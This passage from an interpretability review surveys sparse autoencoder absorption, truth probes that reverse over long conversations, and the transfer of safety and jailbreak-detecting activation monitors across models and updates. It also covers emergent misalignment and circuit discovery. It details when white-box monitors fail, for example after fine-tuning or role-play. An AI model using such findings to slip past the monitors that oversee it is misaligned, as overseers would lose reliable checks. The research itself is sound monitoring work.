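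Artificial data can show whether detection errors come from the SAE or from the activations, because the true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, each with exactly one direction. Many features formed hierarchies, and the directions overlapped slightly. The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, had an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features their latents matched most closely. Logistic probes trained on the same kind of activations reached 0.974, with a recall of 0.968, so the information was present in linear form and the SAEs failed to isolate it fully.

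The comparison somewhat favours the probes. They had labels, used a threshold tuned for each feature, and were tested on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for all 16,384 features, which makes them more likely to mix several features in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features, too. Since every artificial feature has a single realization, the benchmark also can't measure how often a feature in a real network has more than one.

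In a real network, a researcher can train a probe at the same site on examples of the concept where the latent is active, then test it on examples where the latent is inactive. If the probe ranks these missed examples well, its direction still tracks the concept there, and the gap most likely comes from the autoencoder's dictionary. If the probe fails, the network may represent the concept in a second form, but the other usual explanations for failed transfer also remain possible.

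In most of the cases that researchers have traced so far, the cause seems to be the autoencoder's dictionary rather than the network. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, and several latents for one concept are weak evidence that the network represents it in several forms. For example, Joad and colleagues found latents for only one or a few kinds of refusal, but these could result from absorption.

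### Latents with several coordinates

Ordinary latents also split up concepts that need more than one dimension, such as the days of the week. Suppose a concept's activations form a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. Keeping the reconstruction error below 0.1 limits each latent to an arc of about 11.5 degrees, so the SAE needs 32 latents to cover the circle. If the permitted error is halved, it needs 63.

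Training still favors adding more latents when two can be active at once. A unit-length point halfway between two perpendicular latents has a value of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. A new latent pointing at it would need a value of only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that the sparsity penalty favors such extra directions even when two are enough to describe the concept.

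Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative replaces single latents with groups of coordinates. The encoder computes a vector for each group, and the SAE keeps the groups with the longest vectors. It doesn't penalize individual coordinates within a group, so one group can represent a whole circle. In GPT-2, they used 4,096 groups of six coordinates, with 20 groups active at each token, and compared them with three ordinary designs that had the same total number of directions.

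| Measure in GPT-2 | Best ordinary design | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter cases with full absorption | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Interpretability score | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Model performance recovered from the reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The families included weekdays, months, countries and colours. For family absorption, the researchers counted a whole group as one detector but scored ordinary latents individually, which favours the groups. With two coordinates per group instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to the best ordinary design. The identification test is fairer because every design could use up to six directions per family. In the first-letter test, the researchers scored individual coordinates in all designs, so the counting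 method can't explain the lower absorption there.

A group that covers more cases can be harder to label. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of the group's six-dimensional space. If researchers know only that the group is active, they can tell that the text mentions a time of some kind, but they have to read the coordinates to find out which kind.

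Even a group of latents selected for one concept may miss some of the information the network uses about it. Dalili and Mahdavi took the group that best detected months in Mistral 7B and removed the part of the activation that lay in the span of its directions. In prompts that called for the name of a month, the model's probability of giving one fell from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, while removing a random group of directions left it at 86.1 per cent. The remaining 40.9 per cent suggests that the model could still use information about months in other directions or at other sites.

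## How a concept's direction changes within a conversation and between models

A detector may work on a model's first reply but fail later in the conversation or after the developer updates the model. Either the model now represents the concept along a different direction, or the original direction never tracked the concept itself.

### Factual answers on "opposite day"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). They added each question to a conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once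 with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This let them score even the answer the model would not have given.

They fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers to generic questions with no earlier conversation. A margin score summarises how well it does on a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

φ is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. Suppose the two answers score 2 and −1 for one question, and 0.5 and 1 for another. The differences are 3 and −0.5, which add up to a margin of 2.5, although the probe ranks the second pair wrongly. A change that shifts both answers' scores equally does not affect the margin. A negative margin means the probe, on balance, scores non-factual answers higher.

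Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. This instruction weakened the separation, and after two examples of reversed answers the margin was negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B as well. Gemma's own accuracy on generic factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. Chat training rewards factual answers, so in ordinary conversations the factual answer is also the expected one, and the probe could have learned to detect either.

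To separate the two, the researchers refitted the probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. Von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from compliance in a similar way. The refitted direction ranks factual answers higher whether or not the prompt reverses the model's behaviour.

### Conversations that reverse the refitted probe

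The refitted probe still failed in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two that Gemma had not produced. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed positive in both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's own topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in the same way:

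| Accuracy on questions about | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The result appeared at nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality at all, so a bad choice of layer does not explain it. The original probe, fitted without opposite-day examples, reversed in much the same way, so adding those examples gave little protection against the reversal. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version.

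Several variations help narrow down the cause. Holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect to replaying the text. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, though not above zero.

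Stories presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. When the model wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun at a user's request, the scores for related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Mentioning false claims is therefore not enough to reverse the probe. The model may have to assert them in its earlier turns, which had by far the larger effect.

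The effect of steering could also change during a conversation. The researchers fitted a different direction, at the token before the answer, to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma answer "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma answer "No" more often to questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, its effect stayed roughly the same. A steering vector tested on short prompts can therefore have the opposite effect in a long one. The experiment does not show whether the model uses the factuality direction, which comes from a later token.

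### Three explanations of the reversal

One explanation is that the network still represents which answers are true, but along a different direction. A simple change of sign, like the one for black discs in the Othello network, cannot explain the results, because it would also have reversed the generic questions. Those kept their order in the same conversation, at the same layer and on the same kind of token. The direction would have to change only for the topic under discussion. This remains possible because Lampinen and colleagues fitted their directions only to generic questions. A probe trained on the topics of several conversations and tested on another would show whether a more stable direction exists.

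Lampinen and colleagues doubt the second explanation, that the model's represented belief changed and the probe correctly detected it. They think that the model is playing a role and that its underlying knowledge has not changed, because the scores in the scripted argument changed with every speaker, and text written by another model worked about as well as Gemma's own.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* measures changes in truth-probe scores on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play a historical figure such as Darwin raised the scores of that person's false beliefs slightly relative to other falsehoods, but did not move them into the range of true statements. Fine-tuning the model to play the figure raised them by 0.05. The paper also examines a deeper change, emergent misalignment, in which training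 on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model defended 56 per cent of its false claims, compared with 14 per cent for the models fine-tuned to play historical figures. A model can assert falsehoods in character without much change in its truth scores, which makes the full reversal in Gemma more surprising.

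The remaining explanation is that the probe tracked something like "the answer expected here". The refitted probe rules out the simplest version of this, since the expected answer on opposite day is the false one. But a model has to compute its real answer before it can give the opposite, and the probe may track that earlier answer. In role-play, the character's own view would replace the model's real answer. That would explain why generic facts stay stable (the character accepts them), why the scores alternate in an argument, and why fiction has little effect. This version fits the results better than the other two explanations, but nobody has tested it directly.

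Von Klinski and colleagues got a conflicting result with their own probe. They also used Gemma 3 27B, so the model can't explain the difference, yet the probe's AUROC never fell below 0.900 when the model played characters with false beliefs. They used single questions instead of long conversations, read the token that ends the reply instead of the word "Yes" or "No", and kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly. Any of these differences could matter. Until somebody applies their probe to the chakras conversation, it is unclear whether a long role-play makes every truth probe fail or only the one that Lampinen and colleagues fitted.

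### Identical outputs from different coordinates

A probe trained on one network may not work on another, because two networks can produce identical outputs from different activations. In the example below, each network has a two-dimensional final activation and two possible output words. Each word's score is w · h, where w is the word's readout vector and h is the activation. When network A's activation is (h₁, h₂), network B's is (h₁ + h₂, h₂), and B's readout vectors differ from A's so that each word gets the same score in both networks.

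| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Readout vectors of the two words | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) and (0, 1) |
| Activation when the concept is present | (1, −3) | (−2, −3) |
| Resulting word scores | 1 and −3 | 1 and −3 |
| Activation when the concept is absent | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Resulting word scores | −1 and 2 | −1 and 2 |

Networks A and B represent a concept identically except for their coordinates. In A, a probe along (1, 0) scores 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The same probe copied unchanged into B scores −2 when the concept is present and 1 when it is absent, which reverses the ranking. Translating the probe into B's coordinates gives (1, −1), which restores the original scores.

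Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that this is the only kind of difference possible at the final layer under certain conditions. Let h(x) be one network's final activation for the input x, and let Λ be the matrix whose rows are its readout vectors. The starred symbols below belong to the other network. If

Λ\* h\*(x) = Λ h(x)

for every input x, then exactly one invertible matrix G satisfies

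h\*(x) = G h(x) and Λ\* = Λ G⁻¹.

The theorem assumes that both networks' activations have d dimensions, that the first network's activations span all d, and that both readout matrices have rank d, so that every direction affects some output score. The proof picks d words whose readout vectors are linearly independent and stacks them into square matrices L and L\*. Equal scores mean that L\* h\*(x) = L h(x), and L\* is invertible, so G must be (L\*)⁻¹L. If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the activations can differ by a fixed shift as well, which makes the relation affine instead of linear. In an approximate version of the theorem, the average squared error of the best linear map is at most ε²/σ², where ε² bounds the average squared difference in scores and σ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix. A direction that hardly affects the output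 can therefore differ greatly between two networks that behave almost identically.

Lee and Kondor prove exact equivalence only for the final layer, where a single affine step turns activations into output scores. Earlier activations still pass through nonlinear layers, so two networks with identical outputs could encode a concept differently in those activations, with no affine map relating the two encodings. Real pairs of models also break the other assumptions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions and Mistral-7B has 4,096, and their outputs differ.

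Experiments disagree about how far linear maps between models work below the final layer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps that let one model's activations pass through another's output head. The maps sometimes produced coherent text, but alignment failed almost entirely before the last one or two layers. But *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used a linear map between the residual streams of two small Pythia models, and a probe transferred from the 70-million-parameter model to the 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. A map that carries one concept has to preserve much less than a map that supports fluent text, which may explain part of the disagreement.

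### Quadratic probes

If equivalent networks can differ by any affine map, a family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lee and Kondor consider families of continuous functions that are closed under addition and scaling and have a finite number of adjustable coefficients. They prove that the only nonzero families of this kind that do not depend on the choice of coordinates are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant are degree 1, and quadratic probes, which can solve the XOR example, are degree 2.

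They tested quadratic probes on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained 30 linear probes on Pythia models for grammatical properties such as number and tense, and applied them to both the subject and the verb, giving 60 scores per pair. They then trained a second classifier to predict agreement from these scores. The best quadratic version was restricted to one product of two weighted sums of the scores, plus linear terms.

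| Pythia model | Linear | Unrestricted quadratic | One product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The restricted quadratic classifier gained 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points over the linear one. The unrestricted one did worse because it overfitted the training data. Although agreement depends on a product, the linear classifier's AUROC is above 0.5, possibly because singular and plural are not equally common among the agreeing pairs. For instance, if three quarters of those pairs were singular, adding the two scores for "singular" would give an AUROC of 0.75.

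The gain does not show that Pythia stores agreement in a quadratic form, because the subject and verb of each pair came from different sentences. The model never processed them together, so it could not have represented whether they agree. Instead, the classifier computed agreement from the model's representations of each word's grammatical number. For grammatical number itself, a quadratic probe was no better than a linear one in the smallest model (balanced accuracy of 0.917 against 0.919).

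### Moving monitors from Qwen to Mistral

A change within a linear probe's null space does not affect its output, and a change that lies in the null spaces of all the probes in a set does not affect any of their outputs. Lee and Kondor call the intersection of these null spaces the probe-invisible subspace. With 11 probes in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, it has at least 3,573 dimensions. For a set of probes to transfer between two networks, the networks therefore only have to match on the few coordinates that the probes measure.

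Lee and Kondor used this to move 11 safety and sentiment probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B without labelled examples from Mistral:

1. Train the probes on labelled texts in Qwen, at three quarters of its depth.
2. Keep only the coordinates that at least one probe can see.
3. Run about 21,000 different texts through both models and fit a linear map that predicts those coordinates from Mistral's activations.
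4. Apply the original probes to the predicted coordinates.

As a control, they repeated the transfer with an untrained network of Qwen's design in place of Mistral.

| Concept | Qwen | Mistral | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content flagged by moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
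| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

Most of the probes lost little in transfer, so the two models must organise these concepts in partly compatible ways well before the final layer. Jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) is the exception. Mistral may encode it differently, or the texts used to fit the map may have covered it poorly. Transfer also depended on the Qwen layer used. Averaged over the five concepts, transfer from Qwen's layer 7 reached only about 0.6 at every Mistral layer tested, while transfer from Qwen's last layer, 28, reached 0.91 to 0.93.

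The method also failed on concepts that the probes did not cover. In another test, Lee and Kondor used eight probes and left out three concepts, including privacy violations. Only 1.4 per cent of the privacy probe's direction lay in the coordinates that the eight probes measured. The privacy probe transferred to Mistral with an AUROC of 0.677 through those coordinates, but 0.929 through a map that predicted Qwen's whole activation. Mistral's activations therefore contained the information in a form that a linear map could carry over, so the low score came from the choice of probes and is not evidence of a separate encoding in Mistral.

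Lee and Kondor nevertheless see this drop as useful, because the share of a direction that the other probes cover can serve as a warning without any labels. With the whole-activation map, 5 of 21 concepts reached at least 0.75 on all three target models, although the 11 probes covered less than 5 per cent of their directions. Lee and Kondor call these cases "silent failures", but the transfers succeeded. There was no reason to expect success before checking against labels, and the warning would have rejected five working detectors.

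### Distances to shared examples

A probe can also move between models without a fitted map. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by the angles between its activation and the activations of a few hundred fixed example texts. Each text gets one number per example in every model, so a probe trained on these numbers in one model can run in another. Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to choose matching layers.

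A rotation of the activation space preserves angles, but not every affine change does. In the two-network example, the right angle between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in network A becomes 45 degrees in network B. The method can therefore work well only if separately trained models resemble each other more closely than the theorem requires. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85 per cent of the above-chance AUROC that the same kind of probe reached when trained and tested on the same model.

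That average combines very different results. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, probes that predicted the correct option just before the model answered scored 0.962 in their own model and 0.959 after transfer. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 0.891 and 0.725, although the correct option was clearly readable in each target model. Some of the successful transfer may also come from detecting the option the model was about to choose, rather than the correct one. Probes for the chosen option scored at least 0.995 within each model, and the chosen and correct options are mostly the same on questions that models usually get right.

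### Updates to the same model

Developers update a model more often than they replace it with an unrelated one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of cases. Fine-tuning with small added weight matrices did so in 43 per cent. The share of cases with such a drop also varied by concept, from 57 per cent for personal information to 8 per cent for a probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than erased it. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, and realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 failures in a follow-up test.

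A concept's direction can also turn without making a probe much less accurate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models built from them. The difference of means between unsafe and safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUROC ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027. If a rotation of 35 degrees were the only change, the old probe would keep cos 35°, or 82 per cent, of the separation between the classes. In the earlier two-setting example, that would lower an AUROC of 0.998 only to 0.990. On the reasoning models, the probes kept even more of the separation, 88 to 98 per cent, partly because the direction had turned towards dimensions in which the activations hardly vary.

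Whether a probe survives an update may depend more on the type of concept than on the type of update. The two studies seem to disagree about fine-tuning, but Tsatsos used XSTest, the same set of requests as Duan's most stable probe. A probe that survives an update may still not detect the right concept. On a second collection, the transferred probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the requests that sounded harmful but were not.

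The angle between a concept's old and new directions is weak evidence of what has changed in the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the old and new truth probes in Llama 3.3 70B had a cosine of about 0.58 after emergent misalignment. Training a model on a written description of a character changed the direction more, with an average cosine of 0.40, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.12. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of its own set of falsehoods by 0.28.

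## Circuits found on one version of a task and tried on another

Probes and sparse autoencoder latents read activations at a single site, so neither shows how the network produces those activations or what later layers do with them. In circuit discovery, researchers try to learn both by finding a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. But they find the circuit on one set of prompts, just as they train a probe on one set of examples, and the circuit may fail on other prompts for the same task.

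### Finding a circuit

The best-known example comes from a 2023 study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Most methods for finding the circuit behind such a behaviour follow similar steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts. In the altered prompt, a random name replaces the second "John", so the text no longer indicates whether Mary or John receives the drink.
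2. Describe the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output. Pythia-160M, with 12 layers, has 11,467 edges.
3. Patch the edges. Run the network on both prompts and record all activations. Then run it on the clean prompt again while one edge carries its value from the altered prompt. The edge matters if this reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".
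4. Prune the graph by keeping only the edges that matter most.

ACDC, a widely used method from 2023, tests edges one after another. It removes an edge if doing so changes the predicted probabilities by less than a set threshold. This is slow in large networks, so other methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, the rates at which the output would change with each activation. One of them, EAP-IG, moves the input from the altered prompt to the clean one in K steps and computes

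edge score = (a₁ − a₀) × average gradient over the K steps,

where a₀ and a₁ are the edge's activations on the altered and the clean prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose multiplying each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step instead. Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 4 during the second, with gradients of 1 and 3. EAP-IG gives a score of 4 × 2 = 8, while the new method gives 1 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 12, because the activation did all its moving while the gradient was 3. On repeated samples of the same data, the new method found circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

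Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest values. They then check the circuit by letting every other edge carry its value from the altered prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the standard measure of success:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the alternative. A logit is the score a network gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. G is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with every edge altered. If m is 3.5 for the full network, 0.5 for the fully altered one and 2.9 for the circuit, faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0. On a single prompt it can also be extreme just because the denominator is small. If m is only 0.1 higher for the full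 network than for the fully altered one, and 0.3 higher for the circuit, faithfulness is 3. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the very bad scores on individual prompts to this effect.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A circuit can also seem better than it is because the test includes connections that the search removed. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit includes one, the other 99 still work during the test. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edge.

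Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They took the small set of edges that appeared in every circuit they had found for a copying task and tested it both ways. The set's accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where it rose from about 0.12 to 0.97. A researcher who used only the source-level test would have concluded that these edges were almost sufficient for the task.

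### A faithful circuit that combines two mechanisms

Even a strict test of faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition, on entity binding, and on an equal mixture of the two. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to name the contents of one box.

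| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding fail on each other's prompts, so the model handles the two tasks differently. The search on mixed prompts returned one circuit that does well on both, but this circuit is mostly a union of the other two. Of its edges, 28 per cent appear in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. A probe trained on several kinds of truth can likewise succeed by adding up separate directions.

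Prompts for a single task could differ in the same way that addition and entity binding do, without anyone noticing. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing one property at a time, such as the number of people in the sentence, the word order or the use of letters in place of names. They found a circuit for each version in up to three models, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and tested each circuit on related versions. They counted a test as a failure when the circuit performed worse than the target version's own circuit by more than the choice of test prompts could explain.

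| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The largest reported drop was in Qwen2.5-7B with lists of eight items, where a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Poor performance by the model does not explain the drop, since it answered 96 to 99 per cent of questions correctly at the first, fourth and seventh positions.

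If a circuit transfers in only one direction, one version of the task may require everything the other does and something more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, because neither circuit contains everything the other version requires.

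Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for them, then averaging the scores within each group. For all seven of these pairs, this mostly put the two versions into different groups without using their labels. The circuits found for the groups clearly specialised in one version or the other for four of the seven pairs, while random grouping produced some separation for two. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, grouping by edges was not consistently better than random grouping.

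### Different wiring with the same function

Circuits can also look different when the network does the same thing. Makou and colleagues gave Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, after which the correct next word is D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. For each of five models, they ran the ACDC search three times per condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

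They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, average overlap was only 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and 0.39 for circuits from the same band. Repeating the search therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference between circuits from different bands, so that difference is little evidence that the model processes rare and common words differently.

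To compare what the circuits do, Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the others. The second gain is 97 per cent of the first, a ratio they call transfer efficiency. This ratio was between 81 and 96 per cent in the other four models. The edges that seemed specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones.

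In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of a full circuit's performance. The smallest model solved the task only 30 to 67 per cent of the time. The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last token of one prompt with the one from a donor prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the donor prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as when both prompts came from the same band.

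Pruning can produce different circuits from the same mechanism. Suppose a network has two parallel connections, P and Q, and either is enough to carry the copied word. ACDC removes any edge whose removal changes the output by less than 0.0010, and it tests P first. On common words, removing P changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it. ACDC then keeps Q, because removing the only remaining connection would destroy the behaviour. On rare words, removing P changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps it. Removing Q then changes the output by only 0.0008, because P still works, so ACDC removes Q. The two circuits have no edge in common, yet each works on both kinds of word.

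A transfer test that always succeeded would provide no evidence, so Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. The model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt's earlier words and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablating a group of attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating a group of feed-forward layers had the reverse effect. In these models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

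The control shows that the method detects a sharp separation, but not that it would detect a partial one in a pretrained model. The smallest accuracy advantage on a circuit's own band that the main experiment could reliably detect ranged from 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The circuits also include each edge at either all token positions or none, so the search could miss a difference in the positions at which the model uses the same connection. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was between 94 and 99 per cent, and one of the five models had a reliable advantage of 0.019 on a circuit's own band.

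### Why the two studies differ

One study changed how common the words were, which doesn't alter what the copying task requires. The other changed which item in a list the question was about, and a question about the eighth item may require something that a question about the first does not. Rai and colleagues also found that all nine pairs of circuits transferred in both directions on sequence completion, the task most like the one in the Pythia experiments.

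Some of the one-way failures that Rai and colleagues found could still come from the circuit search. Their noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts, but not the differences between circuits found on separate samples of the same version, which were large in the Pythia models. Makou and colleagues found that such differences had almost no effect on performance, but they searched for circuits with ACDC, while Rai and colleagues used a gradient method.

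A transfer can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. Makou and colleagues mainly counted correct answers, while Rai and colleagues used the logit difference, which can fall a long way before an answer changes. In the example with logit differences of 3.5 and 0.5, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.27 has a difference of 0.5 + 0.27 × 3, or 1.31, and still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

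Low overlap between circuits is especially weak evidence of separate mechanisms when no one has tried the circuits on each other's prompts. Wu and colleagues found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts about subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed several sentence templates, which split into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and doubt that a comprehensive circuit for a whole task is feasible, since the number of possible templates is unlimited. The two groups' circuits overlap much less than those for the frequency bands did, so the low overlap is less likely to be an accident of pruning. But we can't tell whether they are separate mechanisms without testing whether a circuit from one group works on the other group's prompts.

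### Heads shared between instructions and examples

Prompts for the same task can differ more than two templates do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They translated the output of each attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into the words it most promotes, and looked for heads whose words describe the task, such as "cities" for capitals or "opposite" for antonyms. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 per cent of these heads were common to both styles when the model answered correctly. The criterion for including a head was loose, because only one of its top ten words had to fit the task in only a tenth of the prompts.

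Two prompt styles can also use the same head without producing the same signal, because a head can write different content for different tasks. One of the heads promoted words for "cities" when the task was to name a capital and words for "companies" when it was to name a producer. Yang and colleagues therefore copied the heads' average activations into prompts that specified no task, such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples raised accuracy to a similar extent, while activations from a related task did not. This result is better evidence that the two prompt styles lead to a common signal than the 73 per cent figure is.

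The shared heads also responded more weakly to prompts the model answered wrongly, and strengthening their output corrected some of those answers. A detector based on these heads could therefore give a low score because the usual signal is weak, rather than because the model has encoded the task elsewhere.

The model also seems to have representations specific to each style. Earlier studies identified attention heads that produce "function vectors", activations that make a model carry out a task when an experimenter adds them to a new prompt. The heads that produce these vectors from examples are mostly different from those that produce them from instructions. A model can therefore represent the same task in some heads that both styles share and in others that are specific to each style, and a researcher who studied only one of these sets would miss the other.

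### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that removing part of a network often changes how the rest behaves, which makes such tests harder to interpret. They measured each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. Its total effect is how much that logit drops when an experimenter ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond.

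For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, lowered it less. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network and might be expected to encourage backups.

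The difference between a layer's direct and total effects does not show where the compensation comes from. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 1.2, later layers have made up for 0.8 of the loss. Another layer may have added 0.5 in support of the predicted word while the late feed-forward layers suppressed it by 0.3 less, or either change may account for the full 0.8. Only the added support from another layer counts as a backup.

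### Finding backup heads

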